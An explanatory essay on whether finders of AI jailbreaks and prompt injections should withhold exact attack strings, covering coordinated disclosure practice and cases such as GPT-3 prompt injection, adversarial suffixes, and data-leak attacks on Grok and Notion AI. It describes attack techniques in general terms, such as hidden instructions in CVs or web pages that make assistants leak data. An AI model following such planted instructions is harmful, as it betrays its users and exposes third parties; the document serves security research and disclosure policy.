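# Disclosing bypasses of AI safeguards: whether exact attack strings should be withheld at first

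## What attack strings are, and how security flaws are normally disclosed

Disclosing AI bypasses means reporting and publishing ways to get past an AI system's safeguards. A safeguard is any defence meant to stop the system from producing harmful output or following hostile instructions, such as training, filters, or limits on what the system may do. A bypass is any input that gets past a safeguard. Most AI systems with safeguards are now built on large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The companies that make or run these systems, and add the safeguards, are called developers, or often vendors in security writing.

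Whoever finds a bypass has to decide whom to tell, how much to publish and when. Software security's decades-old practices for this don't fully carry over to AI. Much of the disagreement is about the attack string, the exact text or sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) that produces the bypass when pasted in. Some people would withhold the string until the developer has a fix. Others would publish it immediately, let the developer decide, or let an outside coordinator set the timing.

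### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and guardrails

A jailbreak is a bypass that the person talking to the model uses to get output the model should refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to write rude limericks. A user asks for one and is refused, then changes the form of the request and gets the limerick. If the same change also worked for a wide range of harmful requests, and perhaps on other companies' chatbots, it would be a universal jailbreak.

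In prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker instead of the user. The attacker may never interact with the model directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the recruiter sees an ordinary CV and a recommendation to interview.

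People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, complained in a blog post (Willison (2024)). By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined a trusted prompt to untrusted text. The difference matters for disclosure because the victims differ. The limerick user wanted the limerick, but the attacker cheats the recruiter, who has no reason to suspect anything.

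A guardrail is a separate filter or classifier that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. In the limerick case, it might be a smaller program that reads every reply and blocks the rude ones. Developers can often update a guardrail without retraining the model, so it is a natural place for a quick fix.

### How much a report can reveal

A technique is the general method behind an attack string, and one technique can yield many strings. Publishing the technique and publishing the string are therefore separate decisions, and a report can also give much less detail than either. The table shows five levels of detail for an imaginary travel assistant that reads hotel reviews.

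| Level of detail | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Somebody has got past the assistant's safeguards |
| Affected systems | The product and version, and any other products with the same weakness |
| Class | It is a prompt injection, as opposed to a jailbreak |
| Technique | The general way to write a review so that the assistant treats it as an order |
| Exact string | The review itself, ready to paste |

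Public notices about AI bypasses already use these gradations. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes flaw reports between finders and companies, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The note names the affected services, gives the class and outlines each technique in a few sentences, but contains no exact string. The title alone of an earlier CERT/CC note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), gives the product, the class and a hint of the technique.

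How much the exact string adds to a description of the technique depends on the attack. Some strings are ordinary sentences, which a reader who understands the technique can write quickly. Others are odd token sequences found by computer search. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed readers to research on such sequences, which push a model towards a chosen answer whatever text they accompany. A reader who has only a description of the search must still run it, so withholding the string should hinder copyists much more for these attacks than for ordinary sentences.

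### From vendor secrecy to coordinated disclosure

Software companies once preferred to say nothing about flaws, and some still do. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* attributes this to a desire to protect trade secrets and avoid bad press, and to the hope that attackers will not find undisclosed flaws. Companies sometimes enforced the silence with non-disclosure agreements. It is hard to establish whether silence worked, since the public doesn't know about the flaws that stayed secret.

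Full disclosure developed in reaction to this. It means publishing all details of a flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists, and usually includes proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates the attack. Researchers could post their findings to mailing lists such as BugTraq, which began in 1993, and the later Full Disclosure. Supporters of the practice argued that customers who knew the full impact could defend themselves and demand action from the vendor, and that other researchers could check the finding. But it puts users at greater risk until the flaw is fixed. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* says that telling the public about a flaw without offering a remedy can give an adversary the advantage.

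Coordinated disclosure is meant to keep pressure on the vendor to fix a flaw while shortening the time users are exposed to it. The finder reports the flaw privately, allows limited time for a fix, and then publishes. The agreed time between report and publication is called the disclosure window, or embargo, and its length depends on negotiation and custom. One reason to limit it is rediscovery, since an attacker may find the same flaw independently.

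Coordinated disclosure is older than the mailing lists. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Official backing came later. When CERT/CC published a full guide in 2017, CyberScoop noted that a US telecommunications agency's working group and the Justice Department had already issued their own guidance. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act now requires suppliers who operate in the EU to maintain a disclosure policy.

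CERT/CC divides the process into six phases:

1. **Discovery.** A researcher finds the flaw.
2. **Reporting.** The researcher tells the vendor or, if necessary, an outside coordinator.
3. **Validation and prioritisation.** The recipient checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against others.
4. **Remediation.** The vendor develops and tests a patch or some other remedy.
5. **Public awareness.** The parties publish the flaw together with the remedy.
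6. **Deployment.** Whoever runs the affected product applies the remedy.

The finder and the vendor can usually manage disclosure between themselves. A coordinator such as CERT/CC helps when the finder is inexperienced, when many vendors share the flaw, or when the finder and vendor are in dispute. The coordinator receives and checks reports, brings the affected companies together to discuss the flaw, develops advice for users and publishes an advisory.

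In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, jointly with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, issued guidance for suppliers titled *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. It says an ideal private report includes a minimal proof of concept. Its list for the public advisory covers an accurate description, affected versions, root cause, severity, signs of exploitation, remedies and credit to the finder, but not proof-of-concept code. The guidance also tells suppliers to avoid blanket restrictions on researchers, such as non-disclosure agreements. Under this model, the developer gets the working exploit and the public gets a description, at least at first. CERT/CC calls publication without such technical details limited disclosure, and withholding an attack string applies the same idea to AI.

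### How an AI bypass differs from a software bug

Software flaws are normally disclosed on the assumption that a fix will arrive, but many AI bypasses have no single faulty line to patch. SQL injection, an old attack on websites, can be fixed. A vulnerable website builds a database command by inserting a visitor's input into its own text, so an attacker can type input that the database runs as a command. Sending the command and the input separately prevents this. Willison (2025) points out that if he makes a mistake in applying this fix and somebody reports it, he can correct the mistake and be fully protected again.

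In September 2022 he hoped that language models might get a similar separation, but by April 2023 he had added a note to his post calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current designs. The reason, according to David C, is that a language model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish instructions from data. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete cure, so he advises developers to limit what a system can do once an attack succeeds. He also warns against just blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

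Jailbreaks raise a similar difficulty. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) observe in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that fixing a flaw in a machine-learning model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Users of a hosted model usually cannot see which version they are talking to, and after a change they cannot reproduce the old behaviour to check what the developer did. So "fixed" can mean that the developer has blocked one string in a guardrail, perhaps within hours, or that the whole technique no longer works, which could take months or never happen. Anyone who promises to withhold a string "until a fix is in place" needs to say which of these would count.

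An attack string is also plain text that anyone can use without further work. CERT/CC's rationale for limited disclosure in software is that missing technical details slow down people who would otherwise write an exploit, but an attack string is ready to use as published. The Decoder reported in September 2022 that prompt injection needed no programming knowledge and was easy to copy, and a recruitment startup's Twitter bot showed this the same month. The bot, released on 15 September, used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to reply to posts about remote work. Strangers soon got it to recite its own instructions and talk of overthrowing the president. Published strings can also end up in attack collections, which are reusable lists that others run against new targets.

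This contrast with software is one of degree, since a SQL injection is also a line of text and many software exploits come ready to run. Hosted AI services have an advantage in the last phase of the process, because a developer that changes its own servers protects every user at once, while a software company must wait for customers to install a patch.

The same string may work on several companies' models. CERT/CC reported that two jailbreaks worked with almost identical wording across the services it named, eight for one and seven for the other, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. A software flaw can also affect many products that share a component, but the companies involved can look up whether they use that component. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that organisations receiving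 a report do not pass it on by default, so someone whose bypass works on six developers' models has to report it to all six. Researchers had asked them where to send a flaw that affected several companies.

A coordinator does that work for the finder but does not make the companies act at the same time. In the April 2025 case, CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published a note covering all of them on 25 April. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had supplied statements and changed their services, but its vendor list shows a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw. Readers could not tell from the note which services were still vulnerable when it was published.

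### The first known report of prompt injection

The earliest known case began on 3 May 2022, when Jon Cefalu of Preamble, a small AI company in California, found that text inside an item GPT-3 was classifying could control the model's answer. He told OpenAI privately the same day. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and, according to an earlier version of its page, suggested ways to reduce the risk on 19 May. Up to this point, the case followed the usual process of coordinated disclosure.

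No fix followed. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* (2025) attributes this to the lack of a quick, easy fix for GPT-3, and says the flaw was still there months later when other researchers found it. According to Willison, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter on 11 September. Willison named the attack the next day. Preamble published its correspondence on 22 September, 142 days after the first email. In a comment on a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2022), Cefalu said the secrecy ended because of the news coverage and because the attack was being used in the wild.

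*Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022) appeared as a preprint on 5 September, six days before Goodside's posts. Seven of its eight authors worked at Preamble. Branch and colleagues printed the template for their attack in full and mentioned that they had reported the flaw to OpenAI. The most detailed level of disclosure was therefore public more than two weeks before Preamble "declassified" anything. This complicates the usual summary, given by Selvi (2022) in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, that the flaw stayed under responsible disclosure until Goodside made it public. The rush of copying nevertheless came after Goodside's posts, which suggests that a string's audience matters as well as its availability.

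This one case does not show whether the four months of silence protected anyone. It also does not show that secrecy prevented a fix, because publicity did not produce one. On 16 September, when the attack was being widely discussed on Twitter, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

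## The case for withholding exact strings until a fix is in place

Supporters of withholding want anyone who finds a bypass to send the attack string to the developer, describe the problem publicly in general terms, and withhold the string from the public until the developer has fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, take roughly this view of powerful jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. They warn that bad actors could use a publicly posted jailbreak to extract dangerous information before the developer patches the model.

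Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Using an exact string takes no skill.
2. A description of the class of attack tells defenders most of what they need to know.
3. Nobody can undo publication, because copies persist and may enter the training data of later models.
4. The finder can give the string to the developer privately.
5. Therefore the string should not be the first thing the finder publishes.

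This argument supports only a delay, so the finder can still publish the string once a fix is in place. Anyone who wants to keep it secret forever needs further reasons. The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that the bypass can do real harm, since few people would bother to delay publishing a string that only produces mildly rude text.

### Strings as data, techniques as ideas

The claim about skill depends on the difference between strings and techniques. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists several ways true information can be dangerous, including two that capture this difference. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example of an idea hazard is using a fission reaction to make a bomb, an idea that may be all the guidance a well-prepared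 weapons programme needs.

Anyone who has an exact attack string (a data hazard) can paste it into the model, while someone who knows only the technique (an idea hazard) must write candidate strings, try them on the model and see which ones work. This extra work is a serious obstacle if the attack needs an odd sequence of tokens, but a slight one if it can be written in ordinary sentences.

Pasting a string is also only part of some attacks. Kuszmar (2026), in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, described jailbreaks that worked on nearly all the major language models. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, the jailbreaks produced instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. A novice could obtain either answer, but could not enrich uranium with a chatbot's reply alone. By contrast, when a prompt injection makes an email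 assistant forward its owner's messages, the attacker needs to do nothing more. The claim that strings need no skill is therefore strongest where the AI system itself carries out the harm, and weaker where a person must still act on what the model wrote.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Defenders can use a published string as well as attackers, so its ease of use does not settle whether publishing it does more harm than good. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the conditions that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. The paper is about AI research that people might misuse, such as text generators that could mass-produce fake news, so applying its conditions to bypasses extends the original work.

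Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the published knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from one another, and whether they can apply it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made exploit code widens this zone to include people with very little expertise. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for attackers who run other people's code without understanding it. An attack string widens the zone in the same way.

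Publication helps defenders only if they did not already know of the problem and can do something about it. Whether they can act depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to distribute.

Software flaws meet these conditions well. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaws on their own, so secrecy protects less. Openness works best in this field, but Shevlane and Dafoe still put the patch first, concluding that there is a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, "at least after the vendor has been given time to prepare a patch".

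Three of the conditions come out differently for a string and for a technique:

| Condition | Exact string | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Unlikely for an odd token sequence, likely for an obvious sentence | More likely, since people can reach the same general idea by different routes |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Almost none | Enough to write or search for a string that works |
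| Can the developer fix it? | A guardrail can block a single string quickly | Perhaps only in part, and perhaps only by retraining the model |

Before a fix, an exact attack string is more dangerous than the technique behind it, because more people can use it. Once a guardrail blocks the string, it is of little use to someone who can only paste it, but the technique can still yield new strings. A finder who publishes the technique on the first day and withholds the string for months may therefore have delayed the wrong one. The two can't always be separated, since a skilled reader can often work out the technique from the string.

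Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argued that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant share of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. For instance, criminals had used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive by telephone, and people can't just stop trusting familiar voices. A bypass of a hosted service is easier to deal with because the developer controls the system. If people run their own downloaded copies of the model, the developer can't fix those copies, so publication stays risky for much longer.

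One objection is that capable attackers will find a bypass whatever the finder does. There is good evidence that they could. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

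A similar dispute arose in 2019, when OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 language model and released it in stages. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version, partly to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that partial publication was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe respond that all potential wrongdoers should be considered, not just the most capable. Experts at a government institute may need six hours, but most people who would misuse a jailbreak are not experts, and withholding a string is meant to hinder them. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway. A researcher should ask what the whole field ought to do, because otherwise everyone who finds a bypass could justify publishing it by saying that someone else soon will.

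### What a description gives defenders

Whether a defender needs the exact string or only a description of the attack class depends on who the defender is. Suppose a company has built an email assistant on someone else's model. If it learns that hostile text in a message can take control of the assistant, it can stop the assistant from sending mail without approval, even if it never sees the text. Its customers can switch the feature off.

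People who build guardrails need more than a general description. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples, which a general description leaves out. The affected developer has these examples if the finder has reported privately. A second developer whose model has the same weakness may not, and has to reconstruct the attack from the description or wait for someone to share it. The claim that a description gives defenders most of what they need therefore holds for businesses and users, but is doubtful for other developers unless they also receive the string privately. Shevlane and Dafoe allow for this kind of sharing, in which researchers circulate some knowledge only among people they trust.

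Descriptions can also do harm. Besides data and idea hazards, Bostrom identified an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a particularly potent possibility increases the risk even when the information is already public. An attacker has many approaches to try, and a notice that one of them works on eight chatbots shortens the search. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking techniques to help them troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. If so, some dangerous users are learning methods and not just copying strings, and withholding only the string would not stop them.

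A string spreads more easily than a method. CNAS proposes that the US government judge jailbreaks partly by "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce them. Its scale runs from a single sophisticated team to an openly published prompt, one step above an openly published technique. The scale ranks these steps but doesn't measure the distance between them, and the gap between the last two will vary from one bypass to the next.

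### Why publication is hard to reverse

Publishing an exact string cannot be undone, whereas a finder who withholds it can still publish it later. This favours waiting when the finder is unsure how dangerous the bypass is.

Chawake (2026) reported in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* that a US judge had ordered a published iPhone exploit taken down after a lawsuit accused a researcher of stealing trade secrets. Such an order removes the original but not the copies other people have already saved. An attack string is even easier to keep than a program, since it fits in a screenshot or a chat message.

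A more speculative argument for withholding is that a published string could end up in a later model's training data, because developers train models on large amounts of web text. The string might then teach the model to produce similar attacks, or it might help the developer teach the model to recognise them. The case for withholding doesn't depend on this argument, because persistent copies already make publication irreversible.

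Irreversibility is a limited argument because, taken alone, it would justify never publishing anything. A string published in a year would be just as hard to retrieve as one published today. Delay can also do permanent damage if an attacker who found the bypass independently uses it on people who might have protected themselves had they known. Somebody else may already have a working bypass. The bug-bounty firm 0DIN stated in *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that 11 jailbreaks from its own catalogue worked on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

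### Why private reporting matters most

The case for withholding an exact string depends most on the claim that the developer can receive it privately. Strings are easy to copy and publication can't be reversed, so there is reason to delay, but a delay helps only if the developer has the string and uses the time to fix the flaw.

Often there is nobody to send a report to. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

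Google has defended its approach by saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs users to feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found a way only to complain about a particular answer, not to describe a jailbreak method. They also dispute that fixes must take so long. If Google is right, though, the case for waiting is weaker, because a finder could wait years for a fix.

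A developer may also receive a string and not fix the problem. According to iGuRu.gr, Kuszmar reported two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing, he retried one of them, which he calls Inception, and says Claude was still vulnerable to exactly the same prompts. CERT/CC had described Inception in general terms in April 2025. If Kuszmar's account is correct, the public description and the private report did not produce a lasting fix, and anyone who published the prompts because Anthropic had marked the jailbreak "resolved" would have released a working string.

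For some bypasses a complete fix may not exist. In June 2026 Willison quoted a defence of prompts that had caused alarm about Fable 5. The defence was that the prompts were requests to find and repair software bugs, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at that work. CNAS argues more broadly that a machine learning model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, and never separates them perfectly. Developers can make bypasses rarer and harder to find, but they can't rule them out.

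Shevlane and Dafoe recount that in 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The researcher wrote that no simple countermeasure would fully work short of abandoning master keys, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. A rule against publishing before a fix was in place would have blocked publication indefinitely.

What a finder should do when private reporting fails depends on how it fails:

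- **The developer has no channel or does not answer.** The finder can try an outside coordinator. If that fails too, a description of the class at least warns users, and the string can stay private while the finder keeps trying.
- **The developer has the string but no complete fix is possible.** "Until a fix is in place" then has no end. The finder needs a date or some lesser goal, such as limits on what the AI system can do once an attack succeeds.
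- **The developer has blocked the string but not the technique.** Publishing the string adds little risk from people who can only copy it, but it may show more skilled readers how to write the next one.

The argument does not support indefinite secrecy in any of these cases, but some reporting programmes require it. Anthropic's bug-bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing even resolved ones without its express consent. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 fits the argument better, since anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

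Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further than a delay. They want non-disclosure agreements to let researchers publicise their work "at a high level" after a fix or a reasonable period, but to keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. That may be wise for a prompt that extracts weapons instructions and might work on another company's model. But withholding material after the delay needs a separate justification, because a developer's need for time to make a fix justifies only the delay itself.

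### Pliny the Liberator's decision in July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for publishing jailbreaks, announced that he had what he called a universal jailbreak and was not releasing it. He doubted that releasing it would be dangerous, but feared that it would lead to more bans on models.

The decision was a departure for Pliny. SecurityWeek reported that shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, he claimed to have "liberated" it and published screenshots along with what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The US government restricted the model within days over a reported jailbreak and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. 0DIN blamed Pliny's jailbreak for the restrictions, while CNAS pointed to reports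 that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed the safeguards.

Pliny kept silent because he worried about how governments would react. He doubted that copyists could do much harm with a string, so he should not be counted as a supporter of the argument for withholding, which starts from that harm. A fix would not necessarily remove his worry, since officials might restrict a model over a jailbreak that no longer works, so it is unclear when his reason for silence would end.

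If the jailbreak was real, announcing it also had a drawback. Pliny withheld the string but told other jailbreakers that there was something to find. Bostrom notes that merely showing something to be possible can encourage others to attempt it, and that secrets have a special allure. It is unclear whether Pliny has since released the string.

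## The case for publishing at once

Some researchers see no point in withholding an attack while they wait for a fix that will never come. Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, made this case in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025). He was writing about prompt injection against AI agents, systems that act for a user, for example by browsing the web or sending email, so his argument does not carry over easily to jailbreaks.

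### Bargury's argument

Bargury starts from the premise that prompt injection can't be fixed. Many specialists still agree. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one of them, the security researcher Ariel Fogel, called it an unsolved architectural problem. Bargury expects that if a developer blocks the reported prompt, another will turn up, often the same day. He thinks blocking can even harm users, because a developer that calls the flaw "fixed" falsely reassures them. Anyone who takes control of an agent can still do whatever the agent can do for its owner.

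Bargury sees a successful prompt injection as evidence of a design choice. Letting an agent use a computer freely makes it both more useful and more dangerous, and he places OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use among the more powerful agents. Organisations must decide how much of this risk to accept, and he doubts that they can do so without "visceral examples of what could go wrong". He also doubts that developers will hold back risky features without public scrutiny. On this view, keeping a prompt injection private protects almost nobody and prevents users from making an informed choice.

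He concedes that private disclosure suits flaws in an agent's architecture, meaning the way the developer has built the system around the model, because developers sometimes take risks without realising it. A later essay from his blog, republished by Zenity Labs as *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, helps to explain why. Training a model to ignore hostile instructions creates a "soft boundary", which usually works but will always have exceptions. Ordinary software can create a "hard boundary", which an attacker can cross only through a bug. Salesforce's Einstein assistant, for instance, displays the customer records it finds without having the model read them, so instructions planted in a record can't reach the model. A developer can repair a bug in a hard boundary, so reporting it privately is useful.

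Informed choice is a good reason to publish when the people at risk are the ones choosing whether to use the system. But the potential victims of a jailbreak that extracts weapons advice may never have used the chatbot. Prompt injection can harm bystanders too. If a recruiter's assistant leaks its notes on job applicants, the applicants are harmed by a risk that the recruiter accepted.

Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes about AI security, agrees that these attacks can't be patched but argues that publishing successful prompts makes things considerably worse, since each one gives attackers a starting point for endless variations (quoted in Miessler, 2025, *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*). Miessler, who works in AI security testing, replies that defenders need to understand real attacks, and that defences would be worth having even if they stopped only 50 to 90% of them, a range he gives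 as illustrative. He also thinks capable attackers already know how to generate variations automatically.

Miessler argues that defenders should learn how attacks work. But he says that he and his friends in the business don't publish prompts that worked against customers, though they might share the technique or the category. His argument therefore supports publishing techniques more clearly than publishing exact strings.

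### The comparison with malware

Bargury proposes treating a prompt injection like malware. Any computer that can run new programs can run malicious ones. Defenders share each new piece of malware publicly as soon as possible, "or rather its hash", as Bargury puts it, instead of reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple and waiting for a fix.

A hash is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a file from its hash. A bank that finds a malicious file can therefore publish the file's hash, and other banks can search their computers for a match without handling the malware. *The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2013), which ranks the clues that help defenders detect attackers, describes hashes as identifying specific malicious files.

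A list of hashes works badly for prompts because a tiny change to the text produces a different hash. If the author of a hostile review on a travel site changes "hotel" to "inn", the hash no longer matches, but a language model will probably still receive the same instruction. The list would catch only people who copied the whole text exactly. It might work slightly better against odd token sequences, since changing a token can spoil the attack, but an attacker can search for a new sequence.

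Malware authors can evade detection by file hash too. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, a guide for security teams, says hashes change so easily that in many cases they may not be worth tracking. Exact matching is even weaker against prompts because rewording a sentence takes no technical skill.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that a prompt has no substitute as safe as a hash. Publishing a hash warns defenders without giving anyone the malware, but publishing a prompt's exact text gives everyone the attack. Bargury's comparison is a good argument for warning people quickly, but it does not show that the warning should contain the string.

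A different kind of fingerprint may partly solve this. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes that when an AI service detects a suspected prompt injection, it should convert the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, then discard much of the detail, leaving a string of ones and zeros. Other services can compare this fingerprint with those of prompts they receive. Because it represents meaning, it should still match after some rewording, and the missing detail makes the original text much harder to reconstruct. The method was designed to protect users' privacy when services exchange warnings. It can't help with an attack that no service has detected, and the fingerprint doesn't show users how the attack is dangerous.

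### Why researchers published adversarial suffixes in 2023

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues made a well-known decision to publish *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The paper described a computer search for adversarial suffixes, which are odd token sequences that a user adds to the end of a harmful request to get an answer. Suffixes found using freely downloadable models also worked on commercial ones. Success rates reached 84% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% against Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% against Claude.

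The researchers told the affected companies before publishing. Their paper avoided quoting full strings to limit harm, but the project's web page included some, and the team released the code for finding more. They thought full disclosure was right because the techniques were simple, similar ones had already appeared in print, and any dedicated team would eventually have discovered them. Other jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so the researchers judged the added harm to be small "for the time being". They expected the risks to grow as people gave models more freedom to act, and hoped to make the danger clear. They also expected their published examples to stop working, but doubted that anyone could solve the underlying problem.

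The researchers' first three reasons concern the technique, so they don't apply to the people Shevlane and Dafoe call "script kiddies", who could paste a suffix but not build the search that finds one. Only their judgement that the added harm was small applies to this group, and that judgement was explicitly about 2023.

Anthropic responded to the paper's publication. Kolter (2023), one of the paper's authors, said in the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that the company had made Claude much more robust by December 2023. He added that his team could still break it with a little manual work, and he used a suffix to bypass GPT-3.5's safeguards live on stage.

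The paper also drew in other researchers. In a retrospective for the AI security company Gray Swan, Zou and colleagues counted more than 400 citations in under a year and described a "gold rush" of work on both jailbreaks and defences. They wrote that their method and its improved versions were still a leading way to break safeguards automatically, so the attention had helped attackers as well. No one can tell how much of the defensive work would have followed if they had published only a description.

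The potential harm has grown since then. In 2023, Kolter conceded that adversarial attacks were not much of a problem for chatbots, but he worried more about larger systems that process untrusted information. By June 2026, according to Poireault, Fogel was warning that a successful injection could make an agent take a chain of real actions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in hacking. Someone publishing a universal jailbreak today could not simply assume, as Zou's team did, that it would add little harm.

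The argument that attackers will find a bypass anyway has become stronger. In November 2025, Miessler expected that almost any attacker would soon be able to get an AI to build an automated attack system with a single request. If so, withholding one string achieves less than it would have in 2023.

Academic practice has moved towards delaying disclosure. *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025) advises researchers to notify the developer, allow a fixed period (commonly 30 to 90 days) for a response, and then release the details. It says the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading language technology research body, have required this since April 2025.

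### When private reports achieve little

Some researchers publish because the developer has not acted on a private report. On 3 June 2026 the security company Adversa AI told xAI, now SpaceXAI, that a hostile web page could make its chatbot Grok send a user's chat history to an attacker, and that the user only had to ask for a summary of the page. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), xAI acknowledged the report but gave no specifics or timetable for a fix. Adversa tried again on 4 and 10 August and got no reply. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa published the next day, 78 days after its first report.

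xAI had responded poorly before. In 2024 the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to make Grok leak data, and his demonstration stopped working a few weeks later. He found a way round whatever had changed and reported that too, but xAI closed the report, saying the flaw had no practical impact, according to Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a post on his blog. Rehberger had answered the company's questions for weeks, as he explained in a passage that Willison quoted, and he published after xAI had closed all his reports as "Informational".

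The Notion case took much less time. Notion AI, an assistant in a popular document app, saved its edits before the user had approved them, and hostile text in an uploaded file could exploit this to leak a document's contents. PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, the researchers' own account, gives the dates. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for software businesses. The researchers learned on 29 December that the report had been closed as "Not Applicable", and published on 7 January 2026. Notion contacted PromptArmor that day and had a fix running that night.

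Low Orbit Security's newsletter *Radar #17* (2026) took this as evidence for the value of public disclosure, though it noted that the timeline was short for a report sent over the holidays. An update to PromptArmor's account weakens that conclusion. HackerOne's staff had apparently assessed the report before it reached Notion, so Notion had not ignored a warning. A message sent directly to Notion's security team might have produced the same fix without telling attackers about the flaw first. PromptArmor also found a data leak in the email assistant Superhuman, which the company fixed quickly, according to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*.

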